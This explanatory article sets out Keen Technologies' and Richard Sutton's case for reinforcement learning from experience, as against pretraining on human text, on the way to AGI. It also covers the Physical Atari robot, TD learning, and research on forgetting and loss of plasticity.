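# Keen Technologies' bet against large language models as the path to AGI

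## What is Keen Technologies betting on, and why did Carmack make the bet?

Keen Technologies is a small research company in Dallas, Texas, that the programmer John Carmack founded in 2022. It aims to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can learn and do the range of intellectual tasks that people can. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others have the same aim and far more money. They have staked most of their effort on large language models, which Keen does not work on.

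A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a program whose behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, developers run an enormous body of human writing through the network and adjust the weights so that it gets better at predicting the next piece of text. Further training usually follows. Once people are using the model, the weights usually stay fixed, so typing a fact into the model does not add it to the weights.

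In reinforcement learning, a machine learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. The reward is a number that measures how well the machine is doing at a given moment; in a video game, it can be the points. LLM developers also use reinforcement learning in the later stages of training, so nobody in this dispute doubts that it works. Keen is betting that a machine can start with reinforcement learning, without first training on human text, and keep learning for as long as it runs.

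### How Keen began

Carmack came to AI late. He had co-founded id Software and written Doom and Quake, built rockets at Armadillo Aerospace, and run the technical side of Oculus, the virtual-reality company that Facebook (now Meta) bought for $2 billion in 2014. While he was at Meta, OpenAI's founders tried to hire him. He recalled in Keen Technologies' *UpperBound 25 talk notes* (2025) that he was flattered because "I wasn't an AI guy." He told Dallas Innovates in its *Exclusive Q&A* (February 2023) that he asked Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, for a reading list, got about 40 papers, and worked through them all.

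Keen announced $20 million of funding in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT came out. The investors included Nat Friedman, the former head of GitHub, Patrick Collison of the payments company Stripe, and the venture firm Sequoia Capital. Carmack could have paid the whole sum himself, but he took other people's money because it would force him to be more disciplined, according to Dallas Innovates' *John Carmack's New Holy Grail*. In December 2022 he left Meta to work on Keen full-time. He worked at first from an upstairs office in his house, with an engineer, Gloria Kennickell, and his brother Peter looking after the finances.

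Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, joined Keen in September 2023. Carmack had twice read the field's standard textbook, which Sutton co-wrote. Sutton kept his posts at the University of Alberta and the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii). Amii's announcement, *John Carmack & Rich Sutton Partner to Accelerate AGI Development* (2023), set the goal of "a genuine AI prototype by 2030". In it, Carmack complained of "fashions that may yet hinder important breakthroughs". Sutton had his own argument against starting from human text. By May 2025 the company had six researchers: Carmack, Sutton, Kennickell, Joseph Modayil, Khurram Javed and Lucas Nestler. Sutton and Javed left in July 2026 to start their own company, Oak Lab, according to The Next Web's *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (2026).

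### Carmack's reasons

Carmack's fullest account of why he went his own way is the 2023 interview. The big laboratories, he said, suffer from a surprising "groupthink". OpenAI had released an image generator, then Google had, then Facebook, all within months, because they hire from the same pool of academic researchers and can quickly reproduce one another's work. (Fast copying is also what one would expect if the shared approach simply worked, so the image generators prove less than Carmack made of them.)

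He then drew an analogy to training a neural network, which is a bit like walking downhill in fog. Each step lowers the error, but the walk ends at the bottom of whatever valley it began in, which may not be the deepest. A common precaution is to start several runs from random places. Carmack argued that since nobody knows the route to AGI, nobody can be sure the industry is in the right valley, and a few people ought to start elsewhere. He called himself one of these "random test points".

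Carmack also thought AGI was about half a dozen insights away. He did not list them, but he said existing systems lacked the kind of associative memory, goals and planning that animals have, and that nothing yet could act like a mouse or a cat. His sign of success would be something like a toddler, which cannot multiply but can be taught. An army of engineers and developmental psychologists could then take over.

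Carmack therefore planned to look for the missing ideas first, through small experiments, and make $20 million last for much of a decade, while other start-ups were raising $100 million or more for warehouses of graphics chips. He suspected that some work from the 1970s to the 1990s had failed only because the computers were too slow, so he was rereading research from that period. He also expected the finished program to be short enough for one person to write, which makes the plan more plausible for a tiny company. He told the journalist David Kushner, in *Masters of Disruption*, that most of the field consists of people with academic PhDs and that his different perspective might prove valuable, though he admitted that he has no strong background in calculus.

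Carmack said Keen had "zero near-term business opportunities" and meant this as a strength, because a lab that finds a billion-dollar product on the way to AGI will be tempted to stop and sell it.

### The odds

Carmack put the chance of "clear signs of life" of AGI at about 60% by 2030, up from the 50% he had given a few years before, and at 95% by 2050. By signs of life he meant a being, running on computers, that most people would recognize as intelligent, conscious and roughly on a human level, even if it had not had a large effect on the economy. Those estimates covered AGI built by anyone. He said of the investment in Keen, "It might pan out, it probably won't," and put the company's own chance at "a couple percent".

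A bet that will probably fail can still be a good one if the prize is large enough. Take a 2% chance and a prize of $1 trillion, the bottom of the range Carmack had in mind when he said that AGI was worth "trillions". The expected value is the chance times the prize:

0.02 × $1 trillion = $20 billion

That is a thousand times what Keen had raised, but the better comparison is with what else Carmack could have done with those years. Brendan Iribe, a former partner from Oculus, wanted to start a company with him that would use AI to make game content, and Carmack thought a billion-dollar valuation was almost guaranteed. A billion is 0.1% of a trillion, so AGI beats the games company on expected value as long as Keen's chance of success is better than one in a thousand. Carmack's estimate of that chance could be almost twenty times too high and AGI would still have the higher expected value.

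This calculation has two weaknesses. First, inventors seldom keep the whole value of an invention. If Keen could keep only a twentieth of that trillion dollars, the two options would have the same expected value, $1 billion. Second, expected value ignores the risk of ruin. A 98% chance of nothing would be a terrible plan for someone living on savings, because the first million dollars changes a life far more than the thousandth does. Carmack readily acknowledged that this is "a bad way for most people to think", but he was already rich and didn't have to worry about ruin.

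The bet looks better for the field than for Keen, because the field can benefit even if Keen only partly succeeds. Many teams already work on large language models, so one more adds little, while even a couple of good ideas from a different approach could be useful to everyone. Bryan Chambers of Capital Factory, one of Keen's investors, made roughly this point when he told Dallas Innovates that any progress by Keen would "add to other people's attempts".

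These numbers also make Carmack's position milder than the phrase "a bet against LLMs" suggests. If AGI is 60% likely by 2030 and Keen has a couple of percent chance of building it, then somebody else will most likely get there first. He told Dallas Innovates that the rest of the industry was heading for "fabulous places", that a company content with valuable products along the way was making "not a bad bet", and that the tools of deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks, LLMs included) would almost certainly carry over to AGI. But he doubted that the current approach was complete. He also saw value in the products. In 2025, in a remark that the programmer Simon Willison reposted, he predicted that AI tools would "allow the best to reach even greater heights".

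### Back to Atari

Carmack spoke publicly about Keen's work in May 2025 at Upper Bound, Amii's annual conference in Edmonton. He was now more explicit about language models. In his notes he wrote that he found their achievements "awe inspiring", but that an LLM can "know everything without learning anything". Pretraining mixes together text from everywhere, whereas people and animals learn from one continuous stream of experience in which their actions affect what they see next.

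Carmack thinks LLMs may need to have their training text randomly mixed. An LLM's weights change in response to huge batches of this mixed text. He argued that a model trained on a library one book at a time would forget each book while learning the next.

Carmack also worried that a model trained on text might manage to learn an unfamiliar environment if simply told to do so carefully, which would count against his own approach. "Even if grotesquely inefficient," he wrote, "that would be an important Bitter Lesson." The phrase comes from a 2019 essay in which Sutton argued that general methods using more computation have, over time, beaten methods built on human knowledge.

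Keen tests its programs on the Atari 2600, a games console from 1977. Carmack first planned a scrolling wall of television and games that a program could explore out of curiosity. He then lost time on Sega games before deciding that it was more useful to be able to compare results with the large body of Atari research. The choice of Atari seems odd at first, because DeepMind had programs learning its games from the screen image alone in 2013, and later programs match or beat the top reported human scores on most of the games that researchers use.

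Programs usually reach those scores after training on 200 million frames, more than a month of nonstop play, for games that a student picks up in an hour or so. Newer programs such as BBF learn far faster, but they also learn in a simulator. Carmack wrote in his notes that "reality is not a turn based game," but the simulator works like one. It shows a frame, pauses for as long as the program needs to choose an action, applies the action at once and shows the result.

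Keen built a robot to play Atari games on a real console. In the 2025 version, a camera filmed the screen of an Atari 2600+ (a modern remake of the console), three small motors moved an ordinary joystick, and a gaming laptop ran the learning algorithm during play. Keen tried eight games, which were Ms. Pac-Man, Centipede, Q*bert, Defender, Krull, Atlantis, Up'n Down and Battlezone. The robot had several problems that never occur in a simulator.

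Some of the algorithms that learned quickly were orders of magnitude too slow at choosing moves, and the game carried on without them. Delay caused a subtler problem, because a move takes effect only after the camera, computer and motors have each added some lag. Older algorithms handled this fairly well, though their performance dropped quickly in Breakout and more slowly in Ms. Pac-Man. Many of the best recent ones fail because they learn by predicting what each action will do, on the assumption that it takes effect immediately. A programmer could write the right delay into the software, but Carmack regards that as dodging the problem. Motors and joysticks also wore out. Carmack was surprised that the hardest job was reading the score off the screen reliably enough to supply the reward.

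Another difficulty, unrelated to hardware, is delayed reward. Most Atari games award points every few seconds, while most human work brings rewards only at the end of a long series of steps. Keen can imitate this delay by giving a program its total score only when the game is over, but that makes learning much harder.

The other is forgetting. A program that masters one game, spends millions of steps on others and then returns to the first starts again at close to random play. It relearns faster than the first time, but Carmack calls the result "unacceptable", since people keep much of a skill for years without practice. Networks forget because every change to the weights shifts the output for every possible screen, at least slightly, and over billions of steps these small shifts destroy what the network had learned. One remedy is to record all past play and train on it again, and Carmack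 sees no objection to storing terabytes. Sutton and Modayil favored learning from each moment once and storing nothing, but Carmack doubted that this could handle varied tasks over days of training.

He proposed a benchmark to expose the problem. A program would cycle through perhaps eight games three times, playing each game for a little under two hours per round, and only the last round would count.

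In the slides for the talk, Keen Technologies' *Research Directions*, Carmack reported modest results for the robot. He called the project "kind of a stunt", reported "decent learning in a few hours of experience", and said human-level play looked feasible.

*Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026) reported firmer numbers the following year. The paper, written for the Reinforcement Learning Conference in Montréal, has Sutton and Carmack among its authors. The team had replaced the console with a small computer that runs the games and displays the reward as a machine-readable tag, which solved the score problem. The rig costs under $1,000 to build, and Keen has released the code and building instructions, as Carmack had promised. The delay from screen to joystick is about 165 milliseconds, close to a human reaction time, not counting the time the network needs to choose an action.

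The learning program was fairly conventional. It made one choice in 64 at random to keep exploring, and it trained on stored experience, as Carmack preferred. Javed and colleagues ran it on six games (Pong, Seaquest, Ms. Pac-Man, Assault, Asterix and Kangaroo), with at least four runs of five and a half hours on each. It improved on all six, and nobody had to intervene during the roughly 145 hours of running. They measured reward per step and gave no human scores for comparison, so it is unknown whether the program played at a human level. The robot has coped with delay and wear, but because each run covered a single game with frequent rewards, it has not yet been tested on forgetting or rare rewards.

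In the most telling experiment, the researchers took programs that had trained for six hours on one robot and moved them to a second robot of identical design. Performance dropped in all six games. In Pong, the paddle repeatedly moved in the right direction but narrowly missed the ball. Play improved in Pong and Kangaroo, the two games in which the researchers let the programs keep learning on the second robot.

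Tiny differences between two copies of the same device were enough to spoil a fixed skill, which is a small, concrete example in favor of Keen's central idea that a machine should keep learning while it works. The result is weaker evidence against pretraining, because a program that had practiced on a hundred slightly different robots might have coped with another. The paper proposes testing how programs with hundreds of millions of frames of simulated practice would do on the real machine.

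## Why does Sutton think human text is the wrong place to start?

Carmack doubts that language models are enough for AGI but thinks much of the work behind them will carry over. Sutton went further in September 2025, when he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that human text is the wrong place to begin. Their conversation, titled *Richard Sutton*, became the best-known statement of that view. Sutton was working at Keen then, but neither man mentioned the company, so the argument is Sutton's own.

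He made it piecemeal, while answering questions. Put in order, it comes to five claims:

1. An LLM predicts what a person would say, which is different from predicting what will happen.
2. Predicting text is not a goal, because it does not change the world.
3. Without a goal there is no right answer, so text cannot supply a "prior", a starting belief for later learning to correct.
4. Animals and infants do not learn by imitation.
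5. Methods that start from human knowledge lose in the end. This is the bitter lesson.

### Predicting people and predicting the world

Sutton uses the term "world model" only for a learned prediction of what will happen next if the agent takes a given action. A robot with a world model predicts that a cup will fall when the robot lets go of it, and if the cup stays up, the robot can learn from the error. Sutton said that LLMs mimic people who have world models, but don't gain a world model by doing so.

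Patel objected that an LLM can sensibly predict a user's reply if asked. Sutton answered, "They will not be surprised by what happens next," meaning that the model does not adjust, whatever the user says.

But a system can predict well without learning from its mistakes, as a printed tide table does. Fixed weights limit what an LLM can learn in use, which is a serious problem, but they don't make its predictions bad. Much human writing also records events, and a program predicting the next line of a chess record or a lab report will do better if it has learned some chess or chemistry.

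Patel (2025) returned to the point a week or so later in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*. He argued that training pushes LLMs to represent the world in depth, and that anyone who refuses to call the result a world model is defining the term "by the process that we think is necessary to build one". Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, called Sutton's way of arguing a form of essentialism, in which someone declares that LLMs can never do something because they lack some ingredient, and then disregards the cases in which they do it.

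Sutton has a better point about actions. A model trained only on text never tries an action and observes the result, and Patel conceded that LLMs are not trained specifically to predict the effects of their own actions. He also replied that LLMs do adjust within a conversation. For example, an LLM working on a math problem may detect that its approach is wrong and start again. This is in-context learning, which does not change the model's weights. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, thought Sutton never fully answered this reply.

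### Goals and right answers

Sutton follows John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, in defining intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals". Patel suggested that an LLM's goal is to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Sutton disagreed because a goal, in his view, has to involve influencing something, and the tokens arrive whether or not the model predicts them.

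Without a goal, Sutton said, nothing makes one reply better than another. A prior is a belief someone holds before seeing the evidence, and evidence can correct it only if there is a truth for it to be about. "Control the center of the board" is a fair prior for a chess player, who can follow the advice and see whether it wins games. Sutton thinks a guess about what a person would say has no such test, so it cannot be a prior.

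This assumes that the goal has to exist when the belief is formed. A map is useful to a traveler who picks a destination after buying it. LLM developers also add the goal later, by pretraining a model on text and then using reinforcement learning to reward it for correct answers or working programs. Patel pointed out in the interview that such models had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and asked whether they didn't have the goal of getting the problems right. Sutton agreed that in mathematics "they can have a goal to find the proof", but he thought mathematics was a special case.

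The head start from text matters because reinforcement learning gets nowhere if the learner never succeeds. Suppose the correct answer to a problem is a string of 20 characters, each with 30 possibilities. A program typing at random would need about this many attempts to hit it:

30²⁰ ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁹

A model without pretraining would never earn a reward to learn from, while a pretrained model that gets the answer right one time in a hundred earns one about every hundred attempts. Even then, Patel estimated that the model learns only about one bit from each attempt, whether the answer was right or wrong, though the attempt may run to tens of thousands of tokens. He wrote that nobody yet knows how to reach Olympiad mathematics or working applications by reinforcement learning from scratch.

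The goals still come from people, and here Patel is closer to Sutton than he sounded in the interview. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) described a supply chain of companies that build practice tasks for LLMs, such as navigating a web browser or writing financial models in Excel. He wrote that this approach would be "doomed" if a machine that learns as people do were close. His argument is a good reason to doubt that the method will scale, but a model that practices on those tasks does have goals.

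### Infants, squirrels and seal hunters

When Patel said that children start by imitating, Sutton answered, "No, of course not." He said infants wave their hands and move their eyes about without anyone giving them examples of how to do either.

In supervised learning, a learner receives the correct output for each input, as an LLM in pretraining receives the actual next word. An animal's outputs are muscle movements, and no teacher can supply those. Sutton gave an example in *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 interview with Sequoia Capital, a venture firm that had backed Keen. A child can hear that the capital of France is Paris, but has to discover alone which mouth movements produce the word. Javed, Sutton's former student and now his partner at Oak Lab, added that moving his own mouth exactly as Sutton does would produce a different sound.

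Karpathy (2025) accepted this in *Animals vs Ghosts*. He wrote that animals watch demonstrations, but other animals never operate them by remote control, which is roughly what supervised learning does to a network.

It is less clear why this should count against LLMs. Patel brought up the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who studies how culture accumulates. A hunter in the Arctic can't work out from first principles how to make bait, find a seal and prepare the meat safely. Each generation has to copy its elders and perhaps improve a step or two. Sutton agreed, but said culture was a small addition to trial and error, and language "a small veneer". He thought that if researchers understood a squirrel, they would be almost all the way to human intelligence. Patel asked what makes humans special, since no other animal can go to the moon or make semiconductors.

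Both men have a point, because they want to explain different things. Computers mastered chess and algebra long before they could walk across a cluttered room, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox, so the abilities a squirrel has may well be the harder ones to reproduce. But someone who wants a machine to do science has reason to care about abilities that squirrels lack.

Karpathy's main objection was that animals don't start from nothing either. A newborn zebra can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes. It could not do this if it began by twitching its muscles at random, as an untrained reinforcement learner does. Evolution has already developed most of this ability and stored it in DNA. AI developers cannot rerun evolution, but they can pretrain models on the internet, which Karpathy called "our crappy evolution".

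Sutton could answer that web pages, unlike the results of evolution, have not been tested against survival. That is true of many web pages but less true of the seal hunter's recipe, which lasted because the people who followed it ate and lived. Much of what people have written down came from trial and error.

Karpathy took the argument further in a later interview with Patel. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Karpathy held that animals use reinforcement learning only for tasks that don't involve intelligence. That seems too strong, given how squirrels get past obstacles to reach a bird feeder, an example Sutton likes.

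Sutton told Sequoia that animals are "a source of inspiration but not constraint" for AI. If so, the absence of supervised learning in nature doesn't rule it out for machines.

### Who owns the bitter lesson?

Sutton's 2019 essay reviews 70 years of AI research, in which researchers repeatedly built what they knew about chess, Go or speech into their programs. This helped for a while, but as computers got faster, programs that relied on search and learning overtook the hand-built ones. The scientist Michael Nielsen quoted the essay's central sentence in his notes on it: "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective".

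LLM developers took this as an endorsement. Karpathy wrote that the essay has become almost biblical among them, and that they ask whether any new idea is "bitter lesson pilled", meaning that more computation alone will improve it. LLMs seem to pass this test easily, since adding computation has reliably improved them, so Karpathy was amused to find that Sutton, who wrote the essay, was not convinced they do.

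LLMs use enormous amounts of computation, but Sutton objects that they use it to learn from human knowledge, and the internet holds only a finite amount of that. He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them, which would make LLMs one more example of the pattern he described. Karpathy thought the criticism was fair, since there is a good deal of human input at every stage of training. People write the pretraining text, curate the examples for later training and design the reinforcement learning tasks.

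Developers hope to get around the shortage of text with synthetic data, which programs generate. Sutton calls this "a big mistake", because a small program can only produce a small world. Javed objects that human experts still have to decide which synthetic data is good.

Go is the usual example. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best players, learned first from records of human games. Its successor AlphaZero learned only from the rules and its own play, and it was stronger. Sutton told Patel that it was stronger because it did without human knowledge.

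Patel drew another moral from the same history. AlphaGo was already superhuman, so the human games had not held it back from that, and AlphaZero also used much more computation. He borrowed a comparison from Ilya Sutskever, who had likened pretraining data to fossil fuel. Coal and oil will run out, but nobody could have gone straight from the water wheels of 1800 to solar panels. Karpathy doubted that Go proves much about the real world at all, because it is a simple, closed game, in essence "a harder version of tic tac toe". (A program can also play millions of games against itself at no risk, which is hardly true of driving or medicine.)

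When Patel asked why one couldn't start with an LLM and add learning from experience, Sutton conceded of starting with human knowledge that "there's never any reason why that has to be bad." But he said it had always turned out badly in practice, perhaps because people get locked into their first approach. This is hard to reconcile with his claim a few minutes earlier that text cannot serve as a prior at all. If starting from human knowledge is harmless in principle, the case against it rests on the historical record. Later in the interview, when Patel asked about research after AGI, Sutton said that record "doesn't necessarily have to apply to the next 70 years".

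The worry about lock-in is still reasonable. Javed told Sequoia that a new approach will almost certainly give worse results before it gives better ones, and that the big laboratories are too tied to their products to accept that. Carmack made much the same point when he complained about groupthink.

Sutton also got unexpected support from Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of LLMs who had been about to attack the bitter lesson in a talk at the Royal Society. After seeing a summary of the interview, Marcus declared in *Game over for pure LLMs* that Sutton now sounded exactly like him. They agree that LLMs lack proper world models, but they disagree about the solution. Marcus wants to combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules, and to build in some innate constraints, which is quite close to what the bitter lesson warns against.

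### Can a language model make a discovery?

In a June 2026 speech, Sutton gave a more testable version of this argument. He compared generative AI to the paper in an old researchers' joke, whose good parts are not novel and whose novel parts are not good. According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, he reasons that discovery requires producing variations, evaluating them, and keeping the ones that work. In his view, an LLM produces plenty of variations but cannot tell which are good, so anything valuable among them "flickers away and is lost".

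This would be wrong about an LLM that can run its own programs and see whether they work, and Sutton did not claim it. His speech was about "ordinary" generative AI, which does not evaluate its output while running. He said that systems with some means of evaluation were capable of "true creativity and true discovery", and his examples included AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for mathematics, and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. AlphaProof's proofs can be evaluated because it writes them in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. He had also told Patel that mathematics is different, because working out the consequences of assumptions is a kind of computation, whereas "the empirical world has to be learned". Lean's rules fix what each step does, but a company has no comparable rules for working out how customers will react to a new price.

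Some evidence suggests that models lose good answers when nothing checks their work, roughly as Sutton described. In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, Jain gave models from two leading families 86 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, and collected eight answers to each. The eight included a correct answer far more often than the model could pick it out, and the gap was wider for more capable models.

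A proof checker like Lean can confirm that a finished proof is valid, but it can't identify which of a thousand half-formed ideas is worth another day's work. To find a hard proof, a system needs either a way to judge which ideas are promising or an enormous number of attempts.

The June argument holds up in the careful form Sutton gave it, but his own examples of true discovery weaken what he told Patel. Claude, the model behind Claude Code, is an LLM that started from human text and was then given goals by reinforcement learning. Jin (2026) reports in *强化学习之父* (*The Father of Reinforcement Learning*) that Sutton cited AlphaProof again in Shanghai in July as evidence for learning from experience, but even AlphaProof began as a pretrained language model. Human text has turned out to be a good place to start, at least where answers can be checked.

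### The strong claim and the weak one

This debate involves two claims. The stronger is that LLMs are the wrong starting point for AGI. The weaker is that they are only part of intelligence and something important has to be added. Someone can reject the first and accept the second, as Patel does. He lists LLMs' inability to learn on the job, their need for huge amounts of data and their dependence on human text as real gaps, but he expects LLMs to reach AGI first and then build successors along Sutton's lines.

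Sutton mostly defended the weak claim when he spoke to Sequoia. He called LLMs "an amazing scientific breakthrough" in the use of language, and his only frustration was that people treat them as the whole of AI. He said skill with language is "like 20 percent or a quarter of intelligence", though he didn't say how to measure that, and it is best read as a figure of speech. He now described LLMs as a positive example of the bitter lesson, because they made it possible to use far more computation, and also a negative one, because they will eventually run short of human data. He also said that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends".

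Javed was blunter. "We can do as much pre-training as we want," he said, but he objected that learning then stops. The concession about pre-training was Javed's, though Sutton did not contradict him.

Sutton has not given up the strong claim. Hu (2026), in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿* (*Turing Award Winner Richard Sutton*), reported that he argued at another event in Shanghai that July that true superintelligence must free itself completely from human preconceptions. He seems to hold both views and to stress one or the other depending on the audience and the question.

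Sutton's objection is also no longer mainly to text. He called current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" when he announced Oak Lab, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*, and a fault in the methods would remain whatever the network learned from. Javed told Sequoia that the algorithms they have in mind could be used to train a new foundation model (a large general-purpose model such as an LLM), which could then keep learning without losing what it knew. He doubted that anyone could simply apply them to an existing model, because the network has to learn how to learn from the beginning.

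## How would a machine learn from experience, and how far has the work got?

Sutton and Javed want their algorithms to run inside an agent that has no separate training phase. For as long as it runs, the agent continually senses, acts and receives rewards, and it learns to act in ways that bring more reward. Sutton told Patel that all the agent's knowledge is about this stream of experience: what will happen if it does a certain thing, or which events tend to follow others. The agent can therefore check its knowledge against what happens next, without anyone telling it whether it was right.

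### An agent in four parts

Sutton's agent has four parts, all of which learn. Take a robot that delivers parcels in an office building.

- Perception turns sensor readings into a description of the present situation, which researchers call the state. The camera may show only a blank wall, but the state should still include the fact that the elevator is behind the robot.
- The policy chooses an action in that state, such as turning around.
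- The value function predicts how much reward is still to come. Its number might rise when the elevator arrives and fall when the battery runs low.
- The world model predicts what each action will lead to, for example that pressing the button will bring the elevator.

A reward is only a single number, and Patel doubted that it could teach an agent everything a new employee picks up about clients and colleagues. Sutton answered that the agent learns its world model from everything it senses, and the reward is a small part of that. The robot can therefore learn the layout of the third floor even during an hour when it delivers nothing.

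Sutton leaves the choice of reward open. It could be winning for a chess program or getting nuts for a squirrel, and he would add a bonus for understanding the surroundings better.

### Learning before the reward arrives

Many rewards come late. Patel's example was the founder of a start-up, who may wait ten years for a payoff. Sutton's solution is temporal-difference (TD) learning, which he invented and which adjusts each prediction toward the one that comes after it:

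V(s) becomes V(s) + a[r + gV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the present state, s′ is the next state, r is the reward received between them, and V(s) is the value function's prediction for s. The learning rate a, also called the step size, sets how far the prediction moves. The discount factor g, a number from 0 to 1, makes distant rewards count for less. With g = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its size.

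Suppose a chess program gives itself a 0.50 chance of winning, then captures a piece and raises its estimate to 0.70. Chess has no reward until the game is over, so r = 0. With a = 0.1 and g = 1, the estimate for the earlier position becomes:

0.50 + 0.1 × [0 + 1 × 0.70 − 0.50] = 0.52

The estimate moves only a tenth of the way to 0.70 because that figure is itself a guess, and the opponent may be about to win the piece back. The rise of 0.20 also reinforces the capture long before the game ends, making the policy more likely to choose it in similar positions. Over many games, the final results, which are not guesses, correct the estimates for earlier and earlier positions. In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro's program TD-Gammon learned backgammon by this method and came to play about as well as the best humans.

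An agent that could only think one muscle movement ahead could not plan a trip to Edmonton, so it needs to plan in larger units. *The Oak Architecture*, the abstract of a talk by Sutton, describes how an agent might form these units for itself. The agent picks out a feature of its world, sets itself the task of bringing that feature about, learns how to do so and what usually results, and plans with that knowledge. A delivery robot might notice that some doors are open, practice opening doors, learn that an open door leads to another room, and then plan its route door by door.

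Most of this hasn't been built yet. In 2022 Sutton and his colleagues in Alberta published a 12-step research program, the Alberta Plan. He told Sequoia Capital that step two, getting deep networks to learn continually, is perhaps the most important because it "unlocks everything else", and he and Javed are still working on it. He said they have "a vision and inklings" for the whole program.

Sutton also said that no system had learned a world model and then planned with it. That is too strong, because DeepMind's MuZero learned a model of Atari games and planned with it. Javed immediately narrowed the claim to models built from abstractions the system had discovered itself.

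### Why the learning would never stop

Sutton and Javed want an agent that never stops learning because of the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is far more complex than any agent in it. One argument for the hypothesis is that the world contains other agents. Javed pointed out that the two largest AI systems in existence could not fully model each other, since each would be as complex as the other. Every agent therefore has to rely on a rough approximation of the world. The best approximation depends on which part of the world the agent is in, so it has to change as the agent moves or the world changes. For example, a new employee has to learn what their particular clients like, which nobody could have taught them in advance.

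Sonya Huang, who interviewed the two men for Sequoia, objected that some self-driving car companies train mostly in simulation and do very well. Javed replied that teams of engineers build those simulators, compare them with real roads and correct them. He would rather have the agent learn a simulator from its own experience, so it could correct the errors itself.

The hypothesis is a good argument for an agent that keeps adapting. It doesn't establish how the agent should adapt, because a person who writes everything down in a notebook is also adapting.

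In their 2025 paper *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Sutton and David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, argued that developers had used most of the high-quality human data or soon would. They also argued that progress from imitating this data was slowing in mathematics, programming and science. Experience has no such limit, because an agent produces more of it by acting, and a more capable agent produces more useful experience. Their best example was AlphaProof, which started from about 100,000 human-written formal proofs and generated about 100 million more through reinforcement learning.

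That is a thousand new proofs for each one written by a human, but checking a proof takes a computer almost no work. Silver and Sutton also wanted agents to learn where feedback is slow. For example, a health assistant would follow someone's sleep and exercise for months, with no way to speed up the process, and learn which advice works.

The prediction about data has held up fairly well, though in a way that helps LLMs as well as competing approaches. LLM developers also generate experience when they train models by reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming, but most of that learning still ends when they release the model.

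Silver has since founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to build what he calls a superlearner. Huang and Lin's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* announced Sequoia's investment and described a system that would discover all knowledge through its own experience, with no pretraining. This relies more fully on experience than Javed's approach, which allows for pretraining.

### Forgetting, and losing the ability to learn

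Changing a network's weights after every new experience is fairly easy, but it can cause catastrophic forgetting, the problem Carmack saw in his Atari programs. Training on large batches that mix old and new material usually prevents this. A robot or a personal assistant, however, has only one stream of experience, and its examples arrive in the order that events happen.

Sutton called forgetting "totally curable". In ordinary training, one step size governs how far all the weights move in response to an error. He would give each weight its own step size and have the network learn the step sizes too. Most would become tiny, so a new example would barely change the weights that hold old knowledge, while a few other weights could still change freely.

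A second problem is that networks trained for a long time gradually become worse at learning, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Protecting old knowledge could make this worse, because a network that protects everything it knows has little room to learn anything new. A network can have loss of plasticity without forgetting, or the reverse, just as someone who can't remember last year's French may still be able to learn Spanish.

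Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues demonstrated loss of plasticity in *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, published in *Nature* in 2024. They made a long series of small tasks from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. In each task a network learned to tell two categories apart, such as guitars and pelicans, and it carried its weights over to the next pair. The pairs were random, so the tasks did not get harder, but under standard training the network's accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a simple linear model. A larger network learned 100 categories, five at a time, and ended up about five percentage points less accurate than one trained from scratch on all of them.

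Sutton's explanation is that a network starts with random weights, which give it a wide variety of units to build on, and training uses up that variety until many units do almost nothing. The researchers addressed this with continual backpropagation. Backpropagation is the standard method of working out how much each weight contributed to an error. The new version also keeps replacing a very small share of the least useful units with new random ones. A new unit doesn't affect the output at first, so it does no harm before training shows whether it is useful. With this change, the network kept its accuracy through thousands of tasks.

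The experiment is convincing about plasticity, but each test covered only the current pair of categories. A network could have passed while forgetting every earlier pair, so the result doesn't show progress on catastrophic forgetting. The networks were also tiny compared with an LLM.

Sutton told Sequoia that separate step sizes and fresh units, combined well, would give "massively superior" continual learning, and that he hoped to achieve this within a couple of years. Other researchers are still working on forgetting too. In *Self-Regulated Neurogenesis for Online Data-Incremental Learning*, Yildirim, Gok Yildirim and colleagues (2026) treat it as a common failing of neural networks that learn from a stream. They study the hard case, in which a network sees each example only once and isn't told when the task changes. Keen's Atari robot avoided this by training on stored experience.

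### Can a model learn without changing its weights?

LLM developers instead leave the model's weights unchanged and give it a better memory. Besides learning in context, many chatbots save facts about a user and look them up later. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares this to the film *Memento*, whose hero can't form new memories and relies on notes and tattoos.

Some products do change the weights. Cursor, which makes programming tools, updates its autocomplete model using data from its many users. Javed accepted this as real continual learning but called it inefficient. He said that pooling the data helps to prevent forgetting, but that he wants to teach his own copy something specific without having to "fight with 100,000 other people" over what it learns.

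Huang suggested a division of labor, with shared skills in the weights and personal details in the context. Javed agreed that context is useful, but he thought some changes are too deep for context to handle. He described people who lose the internal sense of where their limbs are and can no longer walk. Over two or three years, they learn to walk again by watching their feet. It is hard to imagine them relearning to walk from a written note, though it's unclear how much of what people want from an AI model requires that kind of learning.

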